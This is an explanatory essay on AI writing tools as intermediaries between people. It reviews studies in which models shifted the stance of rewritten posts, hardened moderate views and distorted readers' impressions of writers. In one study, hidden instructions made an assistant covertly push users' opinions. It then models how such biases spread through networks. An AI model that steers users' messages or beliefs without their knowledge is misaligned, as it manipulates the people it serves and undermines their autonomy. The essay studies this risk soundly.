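# AI intermediaries as a point of control over human communication

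## What stands between two people when an AI helps them communicate?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that drafts, alters, ranks, filters, summarises or answers messages passing between people. Spam filters are an old example. Newer intermediaries write text, such as when they turn a few notes into an email, soften an angry paragraph, translate a message or summarise a long thread. An intermediary's operator is the company that runs it and sets its instructions and defaults. Google operates the writing tools in Gmail, and Apple operates those on the iPhone.

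A secretary or an interpreter does similar work for one office or one conversation, but a single AI model does it for millions of people at once, under instructions that one company wrote. This raises a worry about power, because whoever controls a widely used model might shift what many people say, what they think or whom they contact, without most of them noticing. Such a shift in one direction counts as steering even if no one intends it.

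Chaudhary and Penn (2024) made an early version of the argument in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*. They wrote that technology companies have a reason to put language models into everything, because doing so makes the companies intermediaries between users and the web. They also found it odd that a machine-learning conference in 2023 banned papers written entirely by language models but let researchers edit and polish their papers with the same tools. On this reading, even experts who thought the models risky treated rewriting as harmless. Chaudhary and Penn mostly fear deliberate manipulation, but steering is a wider notion, since a model can push everyone's prose in one direction without anyone having planned it.

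### Four terms

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. To write an email, it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the email is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers inside the model. The developer adjusts these numbers in training, first on an enormous body of human writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers. There are many acceptable ways to carry out a request like "make this more polite", and training largely determines which one the model produces most often.

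Developers often use those ratings to train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains the reward model to predict these preferences as a score, then adjusts the language model until its outputs score higher. If the raters mildly prefer emails that apologise, the language model will produce more apologies for all its users, even though nobody wrote an instruction to apologise.

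A system prompt is a written instruction that the operator places before the user's text, normally where the user can't see it. The model processes the two together. A typical line is "Keep replies short and friendly." Changing the prompt requires no retraining, and the change can apply to everyone who uses the product.

A default setting is what a product does when the user changes nothing. It need not involve any AI, but it strongly affects how many people the AI reaches. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* reports that Siri AI, the assistant that Apple (2026) released as a beta in September 2026, stays off until the user opts in through the phone's settings. If Apple had turned it on by default, many more people would presumably have used it in its first week.

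### The path of one message

Suppose a tenant's boiler has been out since Tuesday and she starts an email to her landlord. Before she finishes a sentence, a model may suggest the rest of it, based on the system prompt, what she has typed, and perhaps earlier messages in the thread. The model can't change her email unless she accepts the suggestion, but it shows her only one of many possible continuations, such as "whenever you get a chance", which she can accept with one tap. The landlord sees only the finished sentence and can't tell whether she or the model thought of it. Chaudhary and Penn add that if the developer has tuned the model on her past writing, its suggestions may feel like what she was about to say anyway.

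The tenant ignores the suggestion and types "Fix it by Friday or I'm taking it off the rent." Then she has second thoughts and asks for a rewrite. The model receives the whole draft and can change anything in it, including the deadline and the threat. *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google's announcement of January 2026, describes a button called Help Me Write that polishes an email or drafts one from scratch. Apple's Write with Siri can also start from a description of what the user needs. Only the tenant can catch a lost deadline by comparing the result with her draft, because the landlord never sees the draft.

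Translation can take away her ability to check the message as well. If the landlord reads only Portuguese and she reads none, the model can alter any part of her message, and neither of them can compare the original with the translation. If "I'm taking it off the rent" became a polite inquiry about the rent, they would need a bilingual friend to notice the change.

At the landlord's end, a filter may put the email in the spam folder, or a ranking system may place it below twenty others. The text stays the same, but the sorting affects whether and when he reads it. The model uses much more than the one message to do this. AI Inbox, a feature that Google was giving to selected testers in January, identifies a user's "VIPs" from the people he emails often, his contacts list, and relationships it can infer from what the messages say. The landlord sees the order of his emails but not the reasons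 for it. None of this is visible to the tenant, so she can't tell whether her email was buried or the landlord is ignoring her.

If the thread is long, Gmail can show him a summary of its key points when he opens it, and she won't know that it did. The model receives the entire conversation and can leave any part out of the summary, such as the Friday deadline. He can always scroll down and read the original, but the summary is appealing because it saves him from having to.

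When he answers, Gmail's Suggested Replies use the conversation so far to draft a response in his style. He sees the draft and can edit it, reject it or send it with one click. She receives a reply that sounds like him and cannot tell whether he thought about her boiler. Her own software may then summarise the reply for her, and it goes through the same stages as her message did, in the other direction.

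Each person can check the model's work only at their own end, and only with some effort. Neither can compare what one person typed with what the other took in. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory version of this situation. One call to a language model writes an argument from an assigned stance for or against a proposition, and a second call, without access to the first call's instructions, identifies the stance from the text. Quite often, the stance it identifies differs from the one assigned.

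### How many people this touches

Gmail has 3 billion users by Google's count, and The Independent's *Gmail's new AI features, turning it into a personal assistant* calls it the world's most used email service. That figure doesn't measure how many people write with AI, and Google's January announcement of the new features gives no figure for how many people use them. The features began in the United States and in English. Thread summaries, Help Me Write and Suggested Replies were free there, while proofreading and asking questions of one's inbox required a paid subscription. In February Barnes (2026), who runs the Gmail product at Google, announced that some of the features would start to reach business customers, beginning with an early-access group.

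Siri AI could likewise affect fewer people at launch than there are iPhones in the world. Engadget's *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* reports that on phones it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, that it began in English only, and that Apple held it back in China, and in the European Union on phones, tablets and watches. Mint adds that some users who opted in would go on a waiting list. Companies can also withdraw such features, as LinkedIn did with a rewriting button it once offered members.

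Evidence of actual use is better for ChatGPT, because its developer OpenAI publishes data on samples of messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users in August 2026, with writing among the three leading uses. United Nations University, summarising research from 2025, reports that writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of all use. Total use was growing, so this doesn't show that people were writing less with the tool. Writing's share is higher at work, where Liu and colleagues cite more than 40% of use between July 2024 and June 2025, counting translation and summaries. A more recent comparison, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), finds that writing made up 39.64% of work-related conversations in OpenAI's own data and 38.32% in a separate collection of Australian conversations. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up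 to September 2026, writing still comes up more often at work than outside it, though the sample leaves out company accounts.

Company accounts that include figures look broadly similar. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), an analysis of the chat assistant in Microsoft's office software, reports that editing existing text makes up almost a quarter of all use.

According to United Nations University's summary, about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to text that the user supplied. This share matters more than the totals because in these cases a model changes what a person has already said, as with the tenant's draft.

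The reach of AI intermediaries is certainly large, but these percentages don't measure the share of human messages that a model has written or altered. "Writing" on ChatGPT includes short stories and essays as well as letters to landlords. In the Australian collection, fiction alone was 8.48% of conversations, slightly more than editing or critiquing a supplied text. Usage logs also don't show how many of the results anyone sent, so they can't be used to calculate that share.

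### Whose models they are

Products with different names can share the same model or be influenced by it. Gemini, Google's family of models, powers the new Gmail features. It also plays a part in Apple's, though its exact role is harder to determine.

In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Maruccia, in *Apple couldn't build the best AI for Siri, so it's borrowing Google's*, took this to mean that the next Siri would run on Gemini rather than Apple's own models, and added that Apple had no plans to change its existing agreement to use ChatGPT in Siri. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports a more complicated account that Apple's executives gave in June. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple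 used none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Amar Subramanya said that Apple had trained its models on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Gemini's most advanced versions.

Federighi's denial rules out only the Gemini that Google's customers use, so Apple could still be using a custom model derived substantially from Gemini. Apple describes the five models behind its new features as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and says they all started from a common foundation before specialising. The most capable one runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, under an arrangement that Apple says prevents anyone, including Apple, from storing or sharing users' data.

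Apple is the operator. It sets the instructions and defaults, and it says Google cannot read what passes through the system. But a model refined on another model's outputs may take on some of that model's tendencies in tone or judgement, so a bias in Gemini could appear both in Gmail and on the iPhone without either company planning it. The commercial arrangement makes this possible, but how far it has happened would have to be measured.

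### The worry as a chain of claims

"Whoever controls the models could steer millions of people" packs several claims into one sentence. Separated, they are these:

1. The reach is wide. Models from a few companies handle a substantial share of what people write to and read from one another.
2. The effect is real. People who use the tools end up saying or thinking something different from what they otherwise would have.
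3. The changes share a direction. If a model makes half its users blunter and half of them meeker, the average barely moves. Chaudhary and Penn cite a warning that every model adapted from a common foundation inherits its defects, which is one way a shared lean could arise.
4. The changes accumulate, through repetition or through people's influence on each other, and do not fade once the message has gone.
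5. The changes stay concealed. The people concerned do not notice them, or notice and cannot trace them to their source.
6. There is no easy exit. Users of Gmail can turn the new features off at any time, as The Independent points out. On the Mac this has become harder, since MacRumors reported in October 2026 that Apple had removed the single switch that disabled all its AI features. And a person who turns everything off still receives messages that other people's models wrote.

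Some of the six claims matter more than others. The concern depends entirely on the effect being real. A real effect might still be worrying if people knew about it, since they recognize advertisements and buy the products anyway. Accumulation matters less if the aim is to tip one close vote in a single week. None of the claims requires anyone to intend harm. Who could choose the direction of the effect, and who would gain from choosing it, are separate questions.

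Evidence for one claim also does little to support the others. Gmail's 3 billion users are not evidence that anyone's opinion has changed, and an effect on opinions found in a laboratory may not occur in ordinary correspondence. The claims therefore need to be tested one at a time, starting with whether the tools change what people say and think at all.

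## Do AI writing tools change what people say and think?

A writing tool can change a message without changing anyone's mind. A tenant who asks for a politer email may send one that concedes more than she meant to, though her own views stay the same. The email may also change her landlord's impression of her, or she may come to agree with the milder version because she sent it under her own name. Researchers have tested all of these possibilities. They found evidence that ordinary models doing ordinary tasks change texts and impressions, but the evidence that the tools change writers' minds comes from assistants that researchers biased on purpose.

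### What the models do to a text

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models short texts that people had written about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. Some were Twitter posts, which the models had to improve, much as LinkedIn's old rewriting button did. Others were single-sentence arguments from the web, which the models had to turn into posts. The requests resembled what a user might type, such as "Improve the following post". The system prompt always told the model to keep the user's voice and meaning, so a model that followed it would leave the stance unchanged.

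To measure whether the stance moved, Tsirtsis and colleagues scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists of the texts already labelled "in favour" and, separately, of those labelled "against". A text scores close to 1 if its list is much more similar to the "in favour" average than to the "against" average. They repeated this with five embedding models and combined the results, giving more weight to the models that had sorted a held-out sample more accurately.

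The bias in a single rewrite is the score of the model's version minus the score of the person's original post. For example, one Twitter user wrote, ironically, that trying to make the world better must make a person ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. The post scored 0.704. A small Llama model turned it into a proud declaration that standing up for equality made the writer "unapologetically beautiful". That version scored 0.965, so the bias was +0.261.

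Directional bias is the average of these differences over many texts. The sample for each topic was balanced, with up to 200 posts on each side, so if a model made everyone more emphatic, the higher scores for favourable posts and the lower scores for hostile ones would roughly cancel. An average well away from zero means that the model moved people's texts towards one side.

Gemma-3-12b-it, one of Google's smaller models, showed a statistically significant bias on all six of the Twitter topics, towards "in favour" on every one except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic had no significant bias.

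These averages exclude every rewrite that reversed the original's stance, on the reasonable assumption that a user wouldn't post it. But reversals are easier to picture than a shift in a score, so the table gives the percentage of texts whose stance reversed, for Gemma-3-12b-it and for gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model of the nine.

| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
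|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Luna reversed far fewer texts, but its reversals went mostly in the same direction as Gemma's on every topic here except atheism. All nine models shared that direction on feminism, gun control and the death penalty.

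Some of the reversals are absurd. A post cheering on another user with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder came back with #ProChoice. A climate sceptic's sarcastic "SO ALARMING" became sincere alarm about Arctic ice. Users who reread these before posting would presumably catch them, but they might accept smaller shifts, like the one in the feminist post.

The shifts in the table likely have more than one cause. Some probably reflect a left-wing lean, but Gemma moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Asking a model to make a post more engaging may simply produce more cheerful text, and cheerful text about Trump counts as support for him. But cheerfulness can't easily explain why all the models turned texts against the death penalty.

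A model's stated opinions are also a poor guide to how it will bias the text it edits. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models write a statement on each topic, the stance of the statement correlated only moderately with the bias in the rewrites (*r* = 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). On atheism, the models tended to write favourable statements but edit people's posts to be less favourable.

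The audit's weak point is its scoring. The combined classifier scored about 87% of the human posts correctly, but only 82% of those on feminism, the topic with the most dramatic reversals. It also seems to respond to religious tone as much as to argument. One user joked about constantly being asked whether they would become a vicar next. That post scored 0.231 on atheism, and a Gemma model's rewrite, which asks for prayers, scored 0.061. Neither text contains an argument about atheism. No human readers judged the rewrites, and users had no chance to reject them. Still, classifier errors could produce the whole pattern only if they favoured the same side across many models and topics, and the worst reversals are plain to anyone who reads them.

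### How often a stance survives

A model could also garble people's positions without favoring either side. Liu and colleagues tested for this with their two-call chain, in which one call writes an argument and the other reads it. They used nine models, 112 debate propositions such as "We should increase fuel tax", and a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They ran the chain 100 times for each combination of proposition and stance, with arguments limited to 100 words.

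The success rate for each starting stance is the probability that the second call recovers that stance. The stance preservation rate is the average of the five success rates over all the propositions. A perfect chain would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.2. Under default settings, GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.686, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.593.

The breakdown for GPT-5.4 is more interesting than its average:

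| Stance given to the writing call | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 |
| Agree | 0.147 |
| Neutral | 0.703 |
| Disagree | 0.136 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 |

The model almost always preserved strong views but hardly ever preserved moderate ones, about 82% of which came out as the strong version of the same view. All nine models hardened moderate positions more often than they softened strong ones. Trouble judging intensity in the second call probably doesn't explain this alone, since you would expect it to cause mistakes in both directions.

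Hardening opinions is different from pushing them in one direction. If half a town mildly supports a fuel tax and half mildly opposes it, a model that hardens everyone's position leaves the average opinion unchanged. But the town now looks bitterly divided, and each half may start to think worse of the other.

To find out whether the errors came from writing the arguments or from reading them, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition that the use of AI should be abandoned. When the instruction was "agree", all 20 arguments argued the opposite, so the error was in the writing. When it was "disagree", the human majority never read the arguments as strong disagreement but the second call consistently did, so the error was in the reading. Reversals were also common for propositions with words like "ban", which suggests that the models make errors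 when agreeing means opposing something. This is a likelier explanation than a deliberate defense of AI. The human check covered only one proposition.

Simple fixes barely helped. Shuffling the answer options, supplying worked examples and asking the model to check its own output all changed GPT-4o-mini's score by at most 0.02. The only large gain came when GPT-5.4 had to review its work as an outsider would and also reasoned more before answering. This raised its score to 0.775, although it got worse at preserving neutrality.

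The test is harsh because turning "agree" into "agree strongly" counts as a complete failure. It is also artificial because the model gets only a label and has to invent the reasons, whereas a real user would normally supply some. The test also lacks human-written arguments for comparison, and a person told to defend a mildly held view in 100 words might well sound as if they held it strongly.

### What readers think of the writer

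A stance score can't show whether readers would notice the change. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK.

In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three political propositions. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on only the rating, the bullet points or the writer's full paragraph. The writers edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would rather use it or their own. Separate readers, who were told nothing about AI, rated the paragraphs and guessed what their writers were like, covering 29 attributes in total. The main comparison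 excludes cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so it compares people's own writing with AI text they had accepted.

All 29 attributes shifted when writers used AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and slightly less angry. Their paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. With AI, the odds that a reader put the writer in a higher bracket were 5.3 times as great for education and 4.4 times as great for income.

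The three models shifted nearly every attribute in the same direction, and never significantly in opposite directions, so switching from one company's assistant to another's would have made little difference. Giving the model a finished paragraph reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it. Across the 20 attributes measured on a 0–100 scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a number to work from, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" the writer's full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it.

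The shifts also made writers more alike. AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had sounded unsure, but by only 2.6 points for those who already sounded confident.

On the whole, AI distorted readers' impressions of the writers. Röttger and colleagues compared those impressions with what the writers had said about themselves on the same questions, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. It may still have helped readers see some writers more accurately, if those writers were confident and well informed but bad at showing it on paper. Among the writers who preferred the AI's paragraph, 52% said that it reflected their opinion better than their own had.

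The impressions also affected what readers did. In a game with real money, 802 new readers could pass part of a 20p stake to a paragraph's author, knowing that the sum would triple and the author might return some of it. They passed 1.56p more to authors who had used AI than to those who had not. Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than those written without AI.

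Both advantages were largest where AI had most changed the impression of the writer, and the persuasive advantage disappeared where AI had changed it little. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself causes the advantages. That may be right, but AI also changed impressions most where the human paragraph was weak and therefore easy to outperform.

### Why the writers let it through

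The task told the writers to edit the AI's paragraph, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases and preferred their own in about 16%. Laziness probably doesn't explain this, since they had already written a paragraph themselves.

They did object to some of the changes in principle. Asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their writing clearer, they gave an average answer of 81 out of 100. For AI making their politics look more extreme, the average was 35. So either they didn't know AI was doing this, or they knew and thought the trade-off was worth it.

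Röttger and colleagues tested whether ignorance of AI's effects explained writers' choices, using 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing a version. One example was a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they chose. Simple ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a general warning is also a weak tool because it doesn't show people which sentences have changed or by how much.

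Telling the model about the problem worked no better than telling the writer. In a further study, researchers gave the model a 113-word instruction that explained the problem and told it to preserve the writer's stance. The extra extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could be due to chance. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested also shifted people's stances when explicitly told to keep the meaning.

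Reranking did work, cutting the extra extremity by more than half, to 3.4 points. Röttger and colleagues used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two reward models. One predicted how readers would judge the stance of an AI paragraph. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict how readers would judge the stance of a paragraph the writer produced alone. The assistant then generated several candidates, and the system picked the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's, with a heavier penalty for being too extreme than for being too mild.

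However, selecting against extremity reduced the share of people who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own from 58.9% to 48.8%. It also removed about a quarter of the gain in confidence and clarity, because readers who find a writer extreme tend to find the writer confident and clear. A company that fixed the problem this way would have to ship an assistant that its users liked less.

These findings all come from paid participants writing about politics for strangers, using models from 2025. Someone writing to a landlord or applying for a job has more to lose and may edit more carefully.

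### Whether the writer's mind changes too

People can come to hold a view by expressing it. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion partly infer what they think from their own behaviour, including what they have just written. An AI that supplies the words could change a user's opinion in this way without presenting an argument for it.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test with GPT-3, in which 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggested text whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made the model produce suggestions that social media was good for society for one group of these participants, and bad for the other.

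People who wrote with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in a given sentence that social media was good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a later survey without any AI, 45% of the favourable assistant's users said that social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. This effect is small by the usual convention, at about a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers, but large for a task that took about six minutes. The critical assistant's effect on survey answers was about the same size.

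Accepting suggestions just to finish quickly can't explain the whole effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took 11.5% whole from the model. The effect on the text was larger among those who rushed, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes writing.

Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, including only 10% of those who shared its view and 30% of those who disagreed with it. Jakesch and colleagues also asked everyone afterwards what they had believed before the task, and even these recollections differed slightly depending on the assistant.

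It is less clear why the opinions moved. People's posts leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence. If good arguments from the assistant had won them over, their posts would probably have shifted gradually as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues think the change in behaviour played a part, as self-perception theory would predict, but they did not design the experiment to separate the explanations.

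Williams-Ceci and colleagues came closer to doing so in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They gave biased autocomplete suggestions to people writing about several societal issues, with 2,582 participants in all. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and again most people were unaware of the bias. The shift was larger than among people who read similar suggestions as static text, so the arguments alone don't explain it. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

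In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people write with a similarly biased assistant. They interviewed 19 people straight after a writing session, using a replay to jog their memories, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. In traditional accounts of writing, writers first search their memory for ideas, then put them into words and judge the result. The assistant made a suggestion after a pause of about two seconds, when people are often still working out what to say next. Writers began judging the suggestion before they had finished thinking, then elaborated on whatever it had raised. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

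The logs fit this account. An aspect of social media was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had made suggestions about it, even after Bhat and colleagues adjusted for text that people had accepted directly. Part of this association may come from writers influencing the suggestions, because a model that continues a person's text tends to suggest topics the person was already heading towards.

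### From biased assistants to ordinary ones

In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side. Commercial assistants are not this one-sided. At first, the model's suggestions agreed with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the person's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the intended side. An ordinary autocomplete without such instructions should therefore give some protection to people who start with a clear view, and less to people who start without one.

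Bhat and colleagues reply that no assistant is neutral, because every suggestion favors some framing or example over others, and that writers take up suggestions in the same way whether the bias is blatant or subtle. That is a fair argument that ordinary assistants can change minds, but it doesn't establish how much. A milder bias might produce a shift too small to matter. However, participants in the 2023 study used their assistant once, whereas people use real ones every day. Jakesch and colleagues left open how long the shift lasts.

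The kind of help matters as well. The experiments on attitudes used autocomplete, which interrupts people while they are still forming a view. But in most writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask for changes to text they have supplied. They have mostly done their thinking by then, so self-persuasion ought to be weaker, even if the model changes the text a good deal. The people who told Röttger and colleagues that the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own words may be an exception. Researchers could test this directly by giving people an ordinary rewriting tool for a few weeks and measuring their opinions before they start and some time after they stop.

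## Do small biases add up across a population?

Suppose an AI makes a post slightly more favourable to nuclear energy than its writer intended. Her friends read it, become slightly more favourable themselves, and write their own posts, which the AI shifts again. These shifts might accumulate, or they might fade because people mostly keep their existing opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this by placing an AI between the people in a well-known mathematical model of how opinions spread. Following the effect through a real social network would require a large experiment on a live platform, which they recommend but did not run.

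### Opinions as averages

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990. It builds on an older one by Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. DeGroot's model describes how groups reach a consensus, but many real groups never do. Friedkin and Johnsen therefore anchored each person to their starting opinion. At every step, a person averages that opinion with the opinions they currently perceive around them. The weight on the starting opinion is the person's stubbornness, written λ (lambda). Someone with λ = 1 never changes their opinion, and someone with λ = 0 has no anchor.

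For example, opinions on nuclear energy could be scored from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). A woman starts at 0.2, her friends average 0.6, and her λ is 0.3. Her new opinion is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. At the next step she again averages her friends' opinions with her original 0.2, not with the 0.48.

In symbols, the opinion of person *i* at the next step is:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

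Here xᵢ(0) is person *i*'s starting opinion, yⱼ(t) is the opinion that *i* perceives person *j* to hold, and Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that *i* gives to *j*. Each person's shares add up to 1. Some accounts of the model, such as *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), define λ the other way round, as openness to influence.

### The AI as an extra neighbour

Friedkin and Johnsen assumed that people perceive each other's opinions correctly. Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their version, an AI turns each opinion x into a perceived opinion f(x):

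f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The number ν (nu) is the position the AI treats as neutral, the only opinion it passes on unchanged. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, the AI moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so 0.5 becomes 0.53, 0.2 becomes 0.26, and 0.9 becomes 0.89. The formula applies both to a tool that rewrites a post before the writer sends it and to one that explains the post to its reader, because only the gap between what one person thinks and what the other perceives matters.

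Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes its mind.

### From one nudge to a lasting shift

The one-off bias is the average change the AI makes to people's starting opinions before they have influenced each other. It equals (1 − m)(ν − X₀), where X₀ is the average starting opinion. With m = 0.9, ν = 0.8 and X₀ = 0.5, it is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

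Two simplifications make it possible to calculate what happens in the long run. Everyone has the same λ, and influence is balanced, which means that each person receives the same total amount of attention. This is true, for instance, if all influence runs between friends who affect each other equally. Nobody's opinion then counts for more than anybody else's, so one can follow the population's average, X, without knowing who is connected to whom:

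X(t+1) = λX₀ + (1 − λ)[mX(t) + (1 − m)ν]

Without the AI (m = 1), the average stays at X₀, because people's influences on each other cancel out. With the AI, it moves until it reaches a level that reproduces itself. Let S be the distance between that level and X₀. Putting X₀ + S in place of both X(t) and X(t+1) gives:

S = (1 − λ)[mS + one-off bias]

In other words, at each step the AI passes on most of the shift that people have already picked up and adds a fresh dose of bias, and people absorb a share 1 − λ of the total. Solving for S gives the result that Tsirtsis and colleagues prove:

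S = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

For the one-off bias of 0.03, the long-run shift depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.057 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.019 |

At λ = 0.6, the network damps the bias because people keep returning to their first opinions. It amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) > λ. When m = 0.9, this requires λ to be below about 0.47.

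Even where the bias grows, it eventually levels off. At λ = 0.3 the average has shifted by 0.021 after one step, 0.034 after two and 0.043 after three. After five steps the shift has reached 90% of its limit of 0.057. Only a population with no anchor (λ = 0) would end up at the AI's own position of 0.8.

The formula also gives the largest multipliers to weak biases. If the AI moved every opinion halfway to 0.8 instead of a tenth of the way, the one-off bias would be 0.15, but at λ = 0.3 the multiplier would be only 1.08, because an AI that edits heavily also overwrites much of the shift that people have picked up from each other. The total shift would still be larger than with the weaker bias, at about 0.16.

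A shift of 0.057 is nearly six points on a 100-point scale. The number of people who change sides depends on how many were close to the middle, so the shift may not change six per cent of the vote.

### Simulations on real networks

Influence on social media is uneven, because a celebrity affects followers who have no effect in return. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore also simulated the process on a real network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.77 million follower connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma-3-12b-it's rewrites on each topic. At the start of each run, they randomly chose some users as adopters, who put every post through the AI, while the rest never used it.

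In one set of simulations, 40% of users began with a favourable view of abortion and the average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the unfavourable side. It became more favourable as more users adopted AI. The average opinion moved further on topics where Gemma's rewrites were more biased, and networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some individuals' opinions never settled, although the average did.

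With 60% of users as adopters, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This figure is the maximum over many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, not a typical result. In the straight-line formula, a multiplier that large would require a λ of about 0.1 or lower, meaning that people give their own starting opinion no more than about a tenth of the weight. Even with a large multiplier, the shift in opinion may be small if the bias is tiny. The shift itself was largest where users were almost evenly split and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side, which is roughly the situation in a close referendum.

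### How stubborn people are

The result depends heavily on λ, so it matters what λ is for real people. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, ran an online experiment with 861 participants. In groups of six, people estimated how much of a picture was a certain colour, or how many objects it contained. They then saw the others' answers and could revise their own, twice. Most people gave the group's average less than half of the weight. In the first revision, this corresponds to a λ above 0.5, where the network would damp the AI's bias. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* describes another experiment in which people mostly kept their initial opinion, and favoured it even when they compromised.

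That is evidence against large multipliers, but it comes from questions unlike the ones people argue about. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues left out political and religious questions because they wanted to pay participants for accuracy. People are probably more stubborn about abortion than about the number of objects in a picture. They may be less stubborn about a new issue they have hardly thought about, so the AI's bias could grow more there.

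Another, less obvious assumption is that people keep giving weight to their *first* opinion. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues used a different rule, in which people move part of the way from their *current* opinion towards the group's and nothing pulls them back to where they began. If everyone moved 30% of the way at each step, with the same AI as before, the average would get halfway from 0.5 to 0.8 in about 23 steps and then keep rising. In their experiment, however, people were less open to influence in the second revision than in the first, and more than half of the initial disagreement remained at the end. If influence keeps falling, the drift could stall well before the average reaches the AI's position.

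Some evidence suggests that an AI can move the anchor itself. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the answer of an AI that was biased toward "more sad". The share of "more sad" answers among participants' own first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, while people who saw other humans' answers showed no such rise. If writing tools had a similar effect on political opinions, the formula would underestimate the long-run shift. But judging faces for half a second is very different from holding a view on gun control, and these participants knew they were looking at an AI's answers.

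### What else would have to hold

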